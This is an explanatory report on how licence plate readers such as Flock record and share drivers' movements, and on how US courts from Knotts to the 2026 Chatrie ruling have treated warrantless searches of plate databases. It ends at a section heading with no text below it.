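# Governing the tracking of people through their vehicles: plate readers, location data and recognition by appearance

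## How do roadside cameras build a record of where people drive?

A plate reader is a camera system that photographs passing vehicles and converts their number plates into searchable text. Americans usually call it an ALPR or LPR, for automated license plate reader, and the British call it ANPR, for automatic number plate recognition. Each time a vehicle passes, the system stores a record, called a read, with the plate, the picture, the place and the time. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, traces the technology to Britain in the mid-1970s, where it was used in terrorism investigations. American police adopted it in the early 2000s, according to *Eyes on the Road* (Stolmack, 2025), a law review article. The article also quotes a police estimate that over 70 percent of crimes involve a vehicle. The leading American supplier today is Flock Safety, an Atlanta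 company founded in 2017.

The cameras have become a political issue because they record everyone who drives past. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 and moved to a rival supplier under new rules on keeping data and sharing it with federal authorities. Other towns have given up their cameras, and members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate or ban plate readers.

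### One car, one camera

When a car passes a roadside camera, the camera photographs it, and software finds the plate in the image and reads its characters. Kumar and Katare (2026) write in *A Unified Framework for License Plate Identification and Character-Recognition* that most systems use separate neural networks (programs that learn from examples) for these two tasks. They propose a single shared network to save time and memory on small roadside devices.

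Software reads plates much more accurately when it finds the plate first. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a test on 114 still images in which an off-the-shelf text reader got 15.8 percent of plates exactly right from the whole picture and 30.7 percent from the cropped plate. Video improves accuracy further because the software can read the same plate in several frames and take a majority vote on each character. On 33 clips, voting raised exact reads from 66.7 percent, for the best single frame, to 81.8 percent.

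A single wrong character makes a plate reading wrong. The prototype in *An Embedded Real-Time License Plate Recognition System for Complex Traffic Scenes* (2026) read 97.42 percent of characters correctly on one set of test images, many of them unclear, but only 87.88 percent of whole plates. With the same character accuracy and independent errors, software would read about 83 percent of seven-character plates correctly. The prototype is a research system, and commercial ones may do much better. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in its *Opinion and Order* (2026) on the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, described their accuracy as very high, even at night.

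Some errors still get through. Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* says the company will withhold low-confidence reads, and it tells users to confirm the computer's reading before acting on it. Officers do not always do so. Stolmack describes how San Francisco police pulled Denise Green from her car with guns drawn without confirming the reading.

The software also extracts the vehicle's make, body type, colour and distinguishing features, such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker, from the same picture. Flock Safety sells search by these attributes as "Vehicle Fingerprint". The camera holds the data briefly and then sends it to a cloud server. Some cameras read the plate themselves, but Flock's system does this in the cloud, according to one of the company's sales sheets.

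The read then stays on the server until its retention period ends and an automated rule deletes it. Colwell (2026) writes in *How Does Flock Handle License Plate Data Deletion?* that Flock's default period is now seven days, though contracts and local law can lengthen or shorten it. A legal hold can also delay deletion. Deleting a read from the server does not delete copies that officers have already downloaded.

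### One officer, one query

Officers search these records through a web browser or a phone app. In the Norfolk system, an officer can search by full or partial plate, by vehicle attributes, or by both, and can also call up every photograph that one camera took during a chosen period. Flock requires the officer to pick a reason for each search from a menu and offers a field for a case number. The system then returns the matching reads and records in an audit log who searched, when, for what, and the stated reason.

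The software can analyze sightings as well as list them. Motorola Solutions' *Do more than just detect*, a 2025 brochure from another large supplier, advertises a map and timeline of a vehicle's past locations, a "best-address" estimate of where to find it, and a chart of the days and hours when it is most likely to be there. Police can also search for a vehicle that appeared near each of several burglaries, or for vehicles that travel together.

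All of this is historical search, which looks back through stored reads. The other main use is the hotlist alert. Police first put a plate on a list, for example because the car is stolen or a missing child may be inside. The system then compares each new read with the list and notifies officers when one matches. Alerts don't require keeping reads that match nothing, so a system built only for alerts could delete them within seconds.

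A historical search, by contrast, works only if the cameras kept a record of past traffic. A detective who learns on Thursday that a grey pickup left the scene of a shooting on Monday needs Monday's records. Because nobody knew on Monday which pickup would matter, police have to store the movements of people they suspect of nothing, who make up nearly the whole database. Stolmack cites the California State Auditor's finding that 99.9 percent of the 320 million images Los Angeles stored showed vehicles that were not on a hotlist at the time. In Sioux Falls, South Dakota, the cameras detected more than 400,000 vehicles in a month and produced about 2,100 hotlist hits, roughly one in 190, according to KORN Radio's *License plate imaging helps solve theft cases*. That rate depends partly on how many plates police put on their lists. It also counts only vehicles that were already listed when they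 passed, and some of the other reads will later help to solve a crime.

Hotlist alerts and historical searches overlap. Officers can create custom hotlists, and a plate that stays on one for a month can yield a month of dated locations without any historical search. Unlike a historical search, though, a hotlist requires someone to choose the car beforehand.

### Whose cameras, and who can search them

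The most familiar plate readers are fixed cameras on poles. Norfolk's police put theirs mainly at busy intersections, in commercial areas and near freeway ramps. Cameras on patrol cars cover streets without pole cameras and can read the plates of parked cars along the way. In 2024, Seattle's council approved plate readers for 360 police vehicles. Motorola sells portable units that run on batteries or solar power, and software that adds plate reading to a customer's existing security cameras.

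Many of the cameras belong to private owners. Flock's first customers were homeowners' associations, according to ASIS International, a security industry body, and the company later began selling to the police. Private owners can let police search their cameras, as 404 Media's *Home Depot and Lowe's Share Data From Hundreds of AI Cameras* documents at two hardware chains. Norfolk's police could search 43 private cameras in addition to their own 176. Flock says that private customers never see police data.

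Police departments also share their plate reads with one another. Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) explains that a department can keep its reads to itself or share them with a single other agency, every agency within a chosen radius, or agencies across its state. It can also join National Lookup, which lets members search one another's cameras across the country, but only for a complete plate number. Flock told Senator Ron Wyden that three-quarters of its police customers had joined, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Accounts differ on whether nationwide sharing is the default. *Atlanta surveillance is more vast than you think* (2026), an opinion article from the ACLU's Georgia branch in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, describes it as the default setting, but Colwell writes that Flock enrols no agency automatically.

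A town with a dozen cameras can search far beyond its own streets. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that a single search in 2025 reached 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks. Flock says that each search leaves an entry in the audit log of every agency whose cameras it covered. A busy department's log therefore fills up with searches by other agencies.

### How large the networks are

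The best independent count of Flock's cameras comes from Pew. Seets counted more than 100,000 in November 2026 using OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. Flock told Axios in August that it had over 120,000.

A third count comes from Flock's own device records, which a security researcher, Joshua Michael, downloaded in December 2025 through an access token that required no login. DeFlock The USA's *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) found 123,638 plate-reading cameras in service in those records. The group campaigns against the cameras, but its analysis undercut a popular claim among its allies that the network was twice as large as Flock admitted, which is a reason to trust it. Its volunteers had separately mapped 115,062 Flock cameras, and 142,848 plate readers of all makes. Volunteers miss some cameras and may be slow to notice removals, but the two Flock counts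 are close enough that the true figure is unlikely to be far from 120,000.

Figures for users and traffic are less reliable, since most come from the companies. Flock says more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its system, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), while ASIS International puts the number at 7,000 of the country's more than 17,000. Young Americans for Liberty, a group that campaigns against the cameras, cites a figure of about 20 billion plate scans a month, which Flock gave *The Washington Post* in August 2026. That is about 5,500 a day for each camera. Motorola's brochure lists 100.1 million detections a day, or about 3 billion a month, from a network in which more than 3,700 agencies and business partners can share data.

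### From a car to a driver

A plate read does not include anyone's name. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* lists driver identity, address and phone number among the things Flock does not collect, which is accurate for the read alone. But the law requires every car to carry a plate, and the state keeps a register of plate owners. An officer with a plate number can look up the owner's name and home address in a separate database, often within the same minute. Harper (2026), in *Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning*, makes the plate requirement central to the case against the cameras, because drivers must display an identifier that is easy to tie to them or risk arrest.

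Regular trips allow further inferences about a driver. A car that passes one camera outbound at 7:40 every weekday morning and inbound every evening probably belongs to someone who lives on one side of it and works on the other. Reads near a mosque on Fridays, or near a clinic every second Tuesday, support more private guesses. The cameras record only what happens on the road, as the Norfolk court stressed, and cannot track anyone indoors. How much they reveal depends on how many there are and how close they are to the places people visit.

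Unless the photograph shows the driver, a plate read is good evidence of where a car was but weaker evidence of where its owner was. Registration identifies the owner, who may not be driving. If two adults share a car, the record combines both people's trips. A rental car's plate leads to the rental company, whose contract names the customer but not necessarily the driver. People also lend cars to friends, employers own fleets, and a thief who copies a plate can lead the police to the wrong person. The photograph sometimes shows who was driving, since some modern cameras are sharp enough to capture a driver's face, according to Stolmack, though Flock says that it does not use facial recognition.

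### Where a rule can act

Laws and policies can regulate four stages of plate-reader use. Collection rules determine whether and where cameras may be installed and what they may record. Retention rules set how long a read may be kept. Search rules determine who may query the records, for what purpose and with whose approval, and sharing rules determine which other agencies may query them. Virginia regulates the last three stages. Its statute led Norfolk to cut retention from 30 days to 21 and to share camera data only with agencies inside the state, and the Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* defines an audit trail covering every query and response.

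A limit on one part of the system can leave the other parts unchanged. Deleting plate reads after an hour would end most historical searches but hardly affect hotlist alerts. A ban on sharing reduces what outsiders can see, but the local police keep their full record of local drivers.

The main dispute in American courts is over searches, especially whether police need a warrant, a judge's written permission to search a particular place or set of records. To get one, police must show probable cause, meaning facts that give good reason to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. If police search unlawfully, the defendant's usual remedy is suppression, which means the court bars prosecutors from using the resulting evidence at trial.

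Cameras can also recognise a car by its appearance alone, and re-identification software can match a vehicle or person from one camera to the next without reading a plate. Legislators wrote most existing rules with plates in mind.

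## Why have most US courts let police search plate records without a warrant?

Most courts have reasoned that anyone on the street can see a car and its plate, and that plate readers have so far recorded too little of each driver's travel to count as tracking. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia reviewed the earlier cases and found that federal and state courts had sided with the police almost uniformly. Several judges who ruled for the police have warned that a denser network of cameras could lead to a different result.

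The dispute is over whether looking up a plate in a database counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. The word "search" has a narrower meaning there than in everyday speech. Since *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 case about a call from a public telephone booth, courts have asked whether the person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable. If both are true, the intrusion is a Fourth Amendment search and police normally need a warrant. Otherwise the amendment requires neither a warrant nor any suspicion, and any limit has to come from another source, such as a statute.

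### From a beeper to a phone

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a drum of chloroform. They followed its signal as an accomplice drove the drum to a cabin where Knotts ran a drug laboratory. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search. It reasoned that a driver on public roads has "no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another", because he shows his route to anyone who looks, and that the beeper only helped officers do what they could have done by eye.

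Knotts had objected that the same logic would permit round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen. The Court postponed that question, saying it could consider whether other principles applied if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever arose. Massachusetts' highest court later said plate readers raise the question the Court had postponed.

The third-party doctrine also tends to favour the police. Under it, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company. The Supreme Court applied it in the 1970s to bank records and to the phone numbers a person dials. It does not clearly apply to plate readers, because a driver who passes a camera isn't a customer handing over records. In *United States v. Martin* (2024), a robbery case from Richmond, Judge Robert Payne of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia thought the doctrine was not at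 issue, except to the extent that *Knotts* relies on a similar idea of voluntary exposure.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its position to within 50 to 100 feet for four weeks. The Supreme Court ruled against the police, but the majority relied on an old rule about trespass, because the officers had physically interfered with the car. A roadside camera does not touch the car, so that rule does not help drivers who challenge plate searches. They rely instead on two concurring opinions, in which five of the nine justices reasoned that long-term tracking invades privacy even without a trespass. Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed what such a record can reveal, including visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic, a mosque or a union meeting. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that people had never expected the police to catalogue every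 movement of a car over a very long period, because the police could not have done it in practice.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court based a holding on that reasoning. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone location records without a warrant, getting 127 days of records from one company and two days from another. The records contained 12,898 points, about 101 a day, each locating the phone to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held 5–4 that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy "in the whole of their physical movements", and it declined to extend the third-party doctrine to these records. The majority stressed that the tracking was cheap, covered everyone with a phone, and let police look back at the movements of people they had not suspected at the time. It also called its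 decision narrow and said it did not call security cameras into question.

Plate readers are also cheap, record everyone and let police look up past movements. But they do not follow a driver indoors, and they record nothing between cameras. The later cases are largely about how much those two differences matter.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland, applied *Carpenter* to cameras in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). A contractor's planes had photographed about 90 percent of Baltimore for about 12 hours a day, and the contractor kept the images on its servers for 45 days. Each person or car appeared as a blurred dot, and the planes did not fly at night or in bad weather. A closely divided court held that looking at the images was a Fourth Amendment search, because an analyst could follow a dot from a crime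 scene to a house and work out who lived there. Under this ruling, a surveillance program can require a warrant even if it has gaps and police need other information to identify the people it records.

### Four cameras on two bridges

In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case, police suspected a man of supplying heroin to a dealer on Cape Cod. The state had plate readers at both ends of the Bourne and Sagamore bridges, which lead onto the Cape. Officers put the suspect's Hyundai on a hotlist and searched its past plate records, which showed that it had driven onto the Cape on 48 of the 74 days from December 1, 2016, to February 12, 2017. A later alert led to his arrest.

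The court found no search under either the Fourth Amendment or the state constitution. The cameras showed when the car arrived on the Cape and when it left, but not where it went in between. The judges compared this to tracking a phone with only two cell towers.

The judges' reasoning would support a different result for a larger system. They adopted the mosaic theory, under which observations that are harmless one at a time can together invade a person's privacy. With enough cameras in enough places, they wrote, historical plate data would invade privacy in this way, and the state's one-year retention period was already long enough for that. The cameras' locations would matter as well as their number, because a reader near a home or a place of worship reveals more than one on a highway. Hotlist alerts could also become searches if the cameras were dense enough to locate a driver almost whenever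 he drove. Police could still act without a warrant in an emergency, and the driver of a stolen car would have no privacy claim in its location.

Unlike several later rulings, the court also held that judges should consider all the data the government collects or gains access to, not just what prosecutors use at trial. In *Carpenter*, likewise, the Supreme Court considered all 127 days of records, although only four days placed the suspect near the robberies. The Massachusetts judges wrote that ideally they would have weighed every stored read of the Hyundai up to the arrest. But nobody had put those reads in evidence or shown how many cameras the state had, so they could consider only the four cameras on the bridges.

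### Virginia's state courts

Judge Jamilah LeCruise of the Norfolk Circuit Court in Virginia took the opposite view in *Commonwealth v. Bell* in May 2024. A witness to a robbery in neighbouring Chesapeake had given police a minivan's plate number, and a Norfolk investigator found the plate in the city's Flock system. Police stopped the van, and the driver, Jawon Bell, made an incriminating statement. LeCruise suppressed both the photographs and the statement, holding that collecting and storing plates and locations was itself a search. Norfolk then had 172 cameras and kept their data for 30 days, and she agreed with the defence that the result was "a dragnet over the entire city".

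The order is weak on the most important point, whether the police had tracked Bell. LeCruise relied on the number of cameras and never stated how often they had recorded Bell's minivan or what anyone could have learned from those reads. Much of her reasoning concerned possible abuse. She noted that every officer had access without special training, neighbouring departments shared data easily, hackers might break in, and no custodian of the records had testified about how the system worked. Those are good reasons for rules on access and care in admitting the photographs as evidence, but they do not show that tracking had occurred. Payne made a similar criticism in *Martin* five months later. By then the same Norfolk court had decided two further cases for the police on nearly identical facts.

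LeCruise applied her earlier ruling to the case of Ronnie Church, and the Virginia Court of Appeals reversed her in *Commonwealth v. Church* (Beales, 2025). A sergeant investigating an allegation of attempted rape had used Flock to check Church's account of a drive across the city. Three images taken over about seven minutes showed his car on a different route. Judge Randolph Beales wrote for the appeals court that the police had seen a short stretch of one trip on public roads, and that LeCruise should not have reasoned from hypothetical misuse.

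The court left *Church* unpublished, which limits its force as precedent, but in April 2026 it published an opinion that reached the same conclusion, *Robinson v. Commonwealth* (Beales, 2026). Someone had stolen lottery tickets in a series of shop burglaries. When a man tried to cash one, a security camera at the shop filmed a white BMW with black rims but not its plate. A detective entered the make and model into Flock, limited the search to a two-hour window, and got a photograph that showed the plate. The court held that the search was much closer to *Knotts* than to *Carpenter*. It confined the decision to Norfolk's current cameras and declined to say when, if ever, a larger system would require a warrant.

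In *Martin*, too, the police began with the car's appearance in footage of the robbery, which showed an Acura with stickers in its rear windows. An officer looked through 2,500 Flock photographs to find it. Payne held that the stickers were as open to public view as a plate. His reasoning is also relevant to software that recognises vehicles by appearance.

### Norfolk in federal court

The federal suit over the same cameras produced much better evidence, because experts for both sides could examine how often the system had recorded the plaintiffs. The Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm, brought the case for Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, two drivers whom the police did not suspect of any crime. In February 2025, the Institute for Justice (2025) quoted Norfolk's police chief as wanting "a nice curtain of technology" that would make it hard to drive any distance without meeting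 a camera. That month, Judge Mark Davis refused to dismiss the suit because the complaint plausibly described dragnet surveillance. In January 2026, after considering the evidence, he ruled for the city without a trial.

Norfolk had 176 cameras in 75 clusters, with up to four cameras at an intersection, across a city of 66 square miles and about 1,700 miles of road. In four and a half months in early 2025, the system photographed one plaintiff's vehicle about 475 times and the other's about 325 times. The parties disputed those totals, which may have included duplicates and left out partial reads. They agreed that the system fully matched each plate two to three times a day on average. On days with more than one match, matches were on average 45 to 50 minutes and 2.5 to 3.5 miles apart.

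Davis first had to decide what the plaintiffs could challenge. In federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that the court can remedy. He treated the collection and storage of images separately from later searches of the database. The plaintiffs had standing to challenge collection, because the cameras photographed them every time they passed, but not searches, because nobody had looked up their plates outside the lawsuit and they did not expect anyone to.

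The division created a problem for the plaintiffs because in both *Carpenter* and *Beautiful Struggle*, the search occurred when police accessed the data, a step these plaintiffs could not challenge. The city argued that photographs nobody consults cannot reveal anyone's movements, so the case should end there. Davis agreed that the city would win on this view, but instead of deciding the case that way, he asked what the database could reveal if an officer queried it. His ruling therefore addresses historical search directly, even though no such search had taken place.

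Davis concluded that Norfolk's system could not reconstruct all, or nearly all, of anyone's movements. Phone towers and the Baltimore planes covered whole cities, but Norfolk's cameras record a car only at 75 places and usually do not show where a trip began or ended, or where the driver stopped. Davis compared the view to a Baltimore aerial photograph under a sheet of black paper with 75 holes in it. The plaintiffs' vehicles were also among the 5 percent with the most full matches, so most other drivers' records would show even less.

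The plaintiffs argued that under *Beautiful Struggle*, it was enough that plate data could reveal a person's movements when combined with other information. Their experts had shown that the data could help reconstruct a likely route. Davis rejected this as a jigsaw theory. In Baltimore, the images already contained each person's movements, and police needed other sources mainly to identify the person. In Norfolk, officers would have to supply most of the movements themselves, for instance by watching a house or following a car. Davis accepted that a well-placed camera might link a driver to one church or one business, but an ordinary pole camera outside the church could lawfully do the same.

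Davis found some further support in Virginia's statute, which limits what police may use the data for and how long they may keep it. He took it as a sign that plate readers used within those limits do not offend the public's expectations of privacy. The inference is weak, since legislators may restrict a practice because voters find it intrusive, and Davis himself wrote that courts may not simply defer to such laws. He answered "not today" to the question of when Norfolk's surveillance becomes unconstitutional, and did not say how many cameras would be too many.

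### Are data points a good measure?

Davis calculated that *Carpenter* involved 30 to 50 times as many data points a day as Norfolk's system recorded for the plaintiffs. He added that no fixed number determines when police need a warrant. The ratio compares two different kinds of data, since *Carpenter* concerned phone location records and Norfolk's system records passing vehicles.

Many points in a phone record repeat one another. A phone on a bedside table may log the same area all night, while a parked car out of a camera's view produces no reads. The repeated points still show where someone slept, but the record covers fewer places than it has points. Each point is also imprecise. An area of four square miles would cover about 6 percent of Norfolk, whereas a plate read puts a car at a particular intersection at a particular second, with a photograph. In *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025),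 Judge Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio doubted for this kind of reason that comparing the raw figures was much help.

*Sturdivant* also shows how hard it can be to establish how many plate reads police could have obtained. After a series of robberies around Cleveland, a federal analyst searched two plate reader networks for a black Chevrolet with a temporary tag and a bumper sticker. Together the networks had roughly 1,800 to 3,000 cameras in the area. The court file contained 26 photographs of Lawrence Sturdivant's car over six weeks, fewer than one a day. But the analyst appears to have run 80 to 90 Flock searches in three days, and nobody saved the full results. Investigators selected the 26 images, and the number of reads available to them is unknown. Payne likewise counted the three photographs of Martin's car that police had found. Under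 the Massachusetts approach, both courts would have needed to know about every read the police could have obtained.

| Ruling | System | Records of the person or car | Fourth Amendment search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* | Phone towers | About 101 a day for 127 days | Yes |
| *Beautiful Struggle* | Planes over 90 percent of Baltimore | Nearly continuous in daylight, kept for 45 days | Yes |
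| *McCarthy* | 4 plate readers on two bridges | Trips onto Cape Cod on 48 of 74 days | No |
| *Martin* | 188 plate readers around Richmond | 3 in 30 days | No |
| *Sturdivant* | Roughly 1,800 to 3,000 plate readers around Cleveland | At least 26 in six weeks | No |
| *Schmidt* | 176 plate readers in Norfolk | 2 to 3 full matches a day | No |

A count of images also doesn't reflect what police can learn from a missing one. In *Church*, the sergeant noted that no image showed the car at the intersection where Church said he had turned. A missing image is weaker evidence than a photograph, because Flock cameras often fail to capture a passing car, according to testimony in *Martin*.

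More useful measures would be the share of a driver's trips that the cameras catch and how many of the driver's stops an officer could identify. The gaps that Davis reported come closer to this than his ratio does, and they support his conclusion better, because a driver could have visited almost anywhere nearby in 45 minutes and three miles. But the gaps describe single days. At 2 to 3 matches a day, a 21-day database would hold about 40 to 60 reads of each plaintiff's car at any time, and three weeks of reads can show habits that are not apparent from one day. The opinion describes no test of how much an analyst could infer from such a set. The city had the stronger case on the evidence before Davis, but a future plaintiff who commissioned that test might do better.

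### An alert in Mississippi

In June 2025 Calabrese knew of no federal appeals court that had decided, in a criminal case since *Carpenter*, whether querying a plate reader database is a search. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld police use of a plate reader system in March 2026. That case, *United States v. Porter*, involved an alert about a car's current location rather than a month of stored movements. According to Smith (2026), an officer in Gautier, Mississippi, a town with no more than ten plate readers, received a phone alert that a camera had just detected a car associated with Elijah Porter, who was wanted for aggravated assault. The officer found the car, stopped it and discovered a pistol with a device that made it fire automatically.

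Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the system gave only periodic information about cars on public roads, which made it more like the beeper in *Knotts* than the phone records in *Carpenter*. He relied partly on the system's failures, since it had flagged Porter's car earlier that day and the day before, but the officer had not been able to find it in heavy traffic. Smith acknowledged that police could also use the system's historical record to retrace someone's travels, but he reasoned that a record from ten cameras would reveal far less than a phone does.

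The judges worded their ruling broadly, holding that using the plate reader system was not a search. Lower courts in those three states will probably read it that way, at least for small systems. The ruling is much less useful as a guide to historical searches. The officer had a named suspect with an outstanding warrant and needed only the car's current location. He testified that he could look up how often a vehicle had passed the cameras, but he did not know how long the system kept the data. The judges had no month-long record of Porter's driving to assess.

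### When would a network be too dense?

Payne expressly limited *Martin* to the cameras that Richmond had at the time and the three photographs they had taken of the defendant's car. The city had 66 Flock cameras at the time of the robbery in April 2023 and about 100 by July 2024, while the case was still going on. The larger network would probably have recorded the same car more often, even if the defendant's driving habits hadn't changed.

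Calabrese called *Sturdivant* a "close and difficult constitutional question" and decided it mainly on the settled rule that a car's plate and exterior are in plain view. He wrote that the rulings left "serious doubt" about where the limit lies and whether it applies to running the cameras or to querying the database. He found no dragnet surveillance in Cleveland, but said "that day might well be on the horizon". He also noted that investigators seemed to have had enough evidence for a warrant and had been in no great hurry. In such a case, he wrote, getting one would be the best practice even if the Constitution did not require it.

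Davis said that a court might reach the result the concurring justices favoured in *Jones* if a city had a denser system, with a camera at one street corner, "and the next, and the next". That comparison weakens one of the most common arguments for the police, that a camera follows a car and not a person, because *Jones* was also about tracking a car. Davis accepted that long-term tracking of a vehicle can be unconstitutional even if the tracking stops at the driver's front door.

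Since none of these judges named a threshold, police cannot tell in advance when a new camera will make a previously lawful query unlawful. Massachusetts' high court admitted that its approach might cause confusion for a time and trusted courts to draw the line in later cases. Those cases depend on evidence that defendants often lack. To show that a network records all their movements, defendants need every stored read of their car and a map of the cameras, but the retention period may have passed by the time they ask. Calabrese found it odd that unelected judges decide what society considers reasonable, and suggested that juries might do it better where legislatures have not acted.

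The Institute for Justice said it would appeal the Norfolk decision, according to the news site The Record. The Supreme Court considered phone location data again in 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*.

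## Does the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on phone location change the answer?

The ruling gives drivers better arguments, but courts disagree about whether it applies to plate readers. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained two hours of a man's phone location data from Google. In October a federal judge in Oklahoma relied on *Chatrie* to suppress a month of plate reads. That autumn a federal judge in Alabama and a state court in California sided with the police.

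### Two hours of a phone's location

In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. The police had no suspect, but the man had seemed to be talking on a phone as he arrived. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone that was in a certain area at a certain time. The warrant went to Google, whose Location History service logged a user's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters.

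Google first gave the police an hour of anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including movements beyond that 150-meter radius. The police then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

The federal government argued that the police had not needed a warrant because two hours of data reveals little about anyone's life. *Carpenter* had left that question open, since its holding covered only requests for seven days of records or more. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that even a single trip can be private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer. Police could also use a short time window to see who attended a political rally. She added that the Fourth Amendment has never required police to obtain a minimum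 amount of information before their actions count as a search. In *Katz* the police had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation, and an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

Kagan's most important point for plate readers was that the shortness of the extract did little to limit police power, because the police had picked their two hours, with hindsight, out of an "all-encompassing database". She also thought a time limit would be unworkable. If police could take six hours of data without a warrant, could an officer ask for the morning and then, after a half-hour gap, for the afternoon?

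The government also invoked the third-party doctrine. It argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, as only about a third of Google's account holders had. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not tell users how often or how precisely Google would record their location. She wrote that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some act of consent, and that they do not give up constitutional protection by using a phone in ordinary ways.

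Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but rejected the expectation-of-privacy test, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution's text. He reasoned that the data was Chatrie's personal property, and therefore one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects. Google's terms called it the user's information, Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. That reasoning would give drivers little protection, because they cannot edit or delete a police photograph and have no contract that calls it theirs. But Kagan had five votes without Gorsuch, so lower courts must follow her reasoning.

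Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined in part by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. He compared the data to bank records, which customers also give to a company that uses them for its own purposes. He argued that the facts that justified *Carpenter* were missing, because the police obtained only two hours of data, centred on a public place, from a service that Chatrie could have left off. He also objected that the ruling was advisory. Google moved the data onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Alito read the majority as requiring a warrant whenever police get phone location data from a company, however brief the period, and he predicted that courts would extend the rule to other digital records.

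The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid, including whether police had probable cause at each of the three steps and whether the warrant defined the search narrowly enough. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have held that the last two steps failed because officers, not a judge, chose whose data to examine. Prosecutors may still be able to use the evidence under the good-faith exception, which generally admits evidence that police obtained by reasonably relying on a warrant later found invalid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) treats that use of the exception as almost certain.

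### What carries over to plate readers

The government had relied on *Knotts*, in which police used a beeper to follow a car. Kagan distinguished that case partly because a beeper is rudimentary technology and partly because the police had followed the car only on public roads, whereas a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Means for ALPR Technology* (2026) emphasizes the public-road distinction and concludes that the ruling reinforces the lawfulness of cameras at fixed points on public roads.

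The opinion is less favorable to Flock than that suggests. Kagan also wrote that five justices in *Jones* had considered GPS tracking of a car a search despite *Knotts*, and a GPS tracker follows a car mostly along public roads. Being on a public road therefore does not by itself defeat a driver's privacy claim. But a plate reader, unlike a GPS tracker, does not record a car's location continuously. Kagan's point about the database has the same limit, because she was troubled that police could access all of a phone user's movements. If a plate database holds only scattered moments of a driver's travel, even its full contents may reveal too little to raise the same concern.

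Her point about results is easier to apply to vehicle tracking. She wrote that whether police conduct a search does not depend on what they find, because an officer cannot know that in advance. In the Richmond robbery case, Judge Payne had relied on police finding only three photographs of the defendant's car. That reasoning is hard to defend after *Chatrie*. Courts should ask what a query could have returned, as Judge Davis did in Norfolk.

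The consent argument was never strong for plate readers and is now weaker. Chatrie could have switched off Location History, but drivers can't switch off plate readers. After *Chatrie*, the police can still argue that anyone on the street can see the plate.

### A California plate in Oklahoma

*United States v. Kyle* began in May 2026, when Melisa Kyle drove past Freddie Alaniz, a Tulsa County deputy sheriff parked beside a highway. Her Mazda SUV, which had a California plate, was a rental, according to Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026).

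Press accounts differ on whether Deputy Alaniz searched Flock before or after he stopped Kyle. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) gives both orders at different points. The opinion by Judge Sara Hill of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Oklahoma, in the passages that Bot Mutiny's *Federal Judge Rules a Deputy's Warrantless Flock Search Was Unconstitutional* (2026) reproduces, supports the account that he searched first. Alaniz pulled out to follow the Mazda "for no apparent reason" other than its California plate, and he ran the plate through Flock. He then stopped Kyle, citing a lane change without a signal, and questioned her about her travel while he continued to look through the plate records. When he searched the car, he found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

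The query had returned a month of data, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Unless Kyle had rented the Mazda for the whole month, some of those sightings recorded other customers' trips.

Hill ruled on October 1, citing *Chatrie* repeatedly, that the query was an unconstitutional warrantless search. She suppressed the Flock data. She also suppressed the evidence from the car, because Alaniz had decided to search it mainly because of that data. She accepted that plate readers reveal less than phones do, but she thought they raised a constitutional problem because police could passively record people's whereabouts over "an extended period of time" and later use the record for any purpose.

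Hill answered the argument that a car on a public road is in plain view by saying that phones also move through public places where people can see their owners. That is true, but phones also go indoors, and Kagan emphasized that difference. *Jones* supports Hill better because it concerned a car.

### Two rulings for the police

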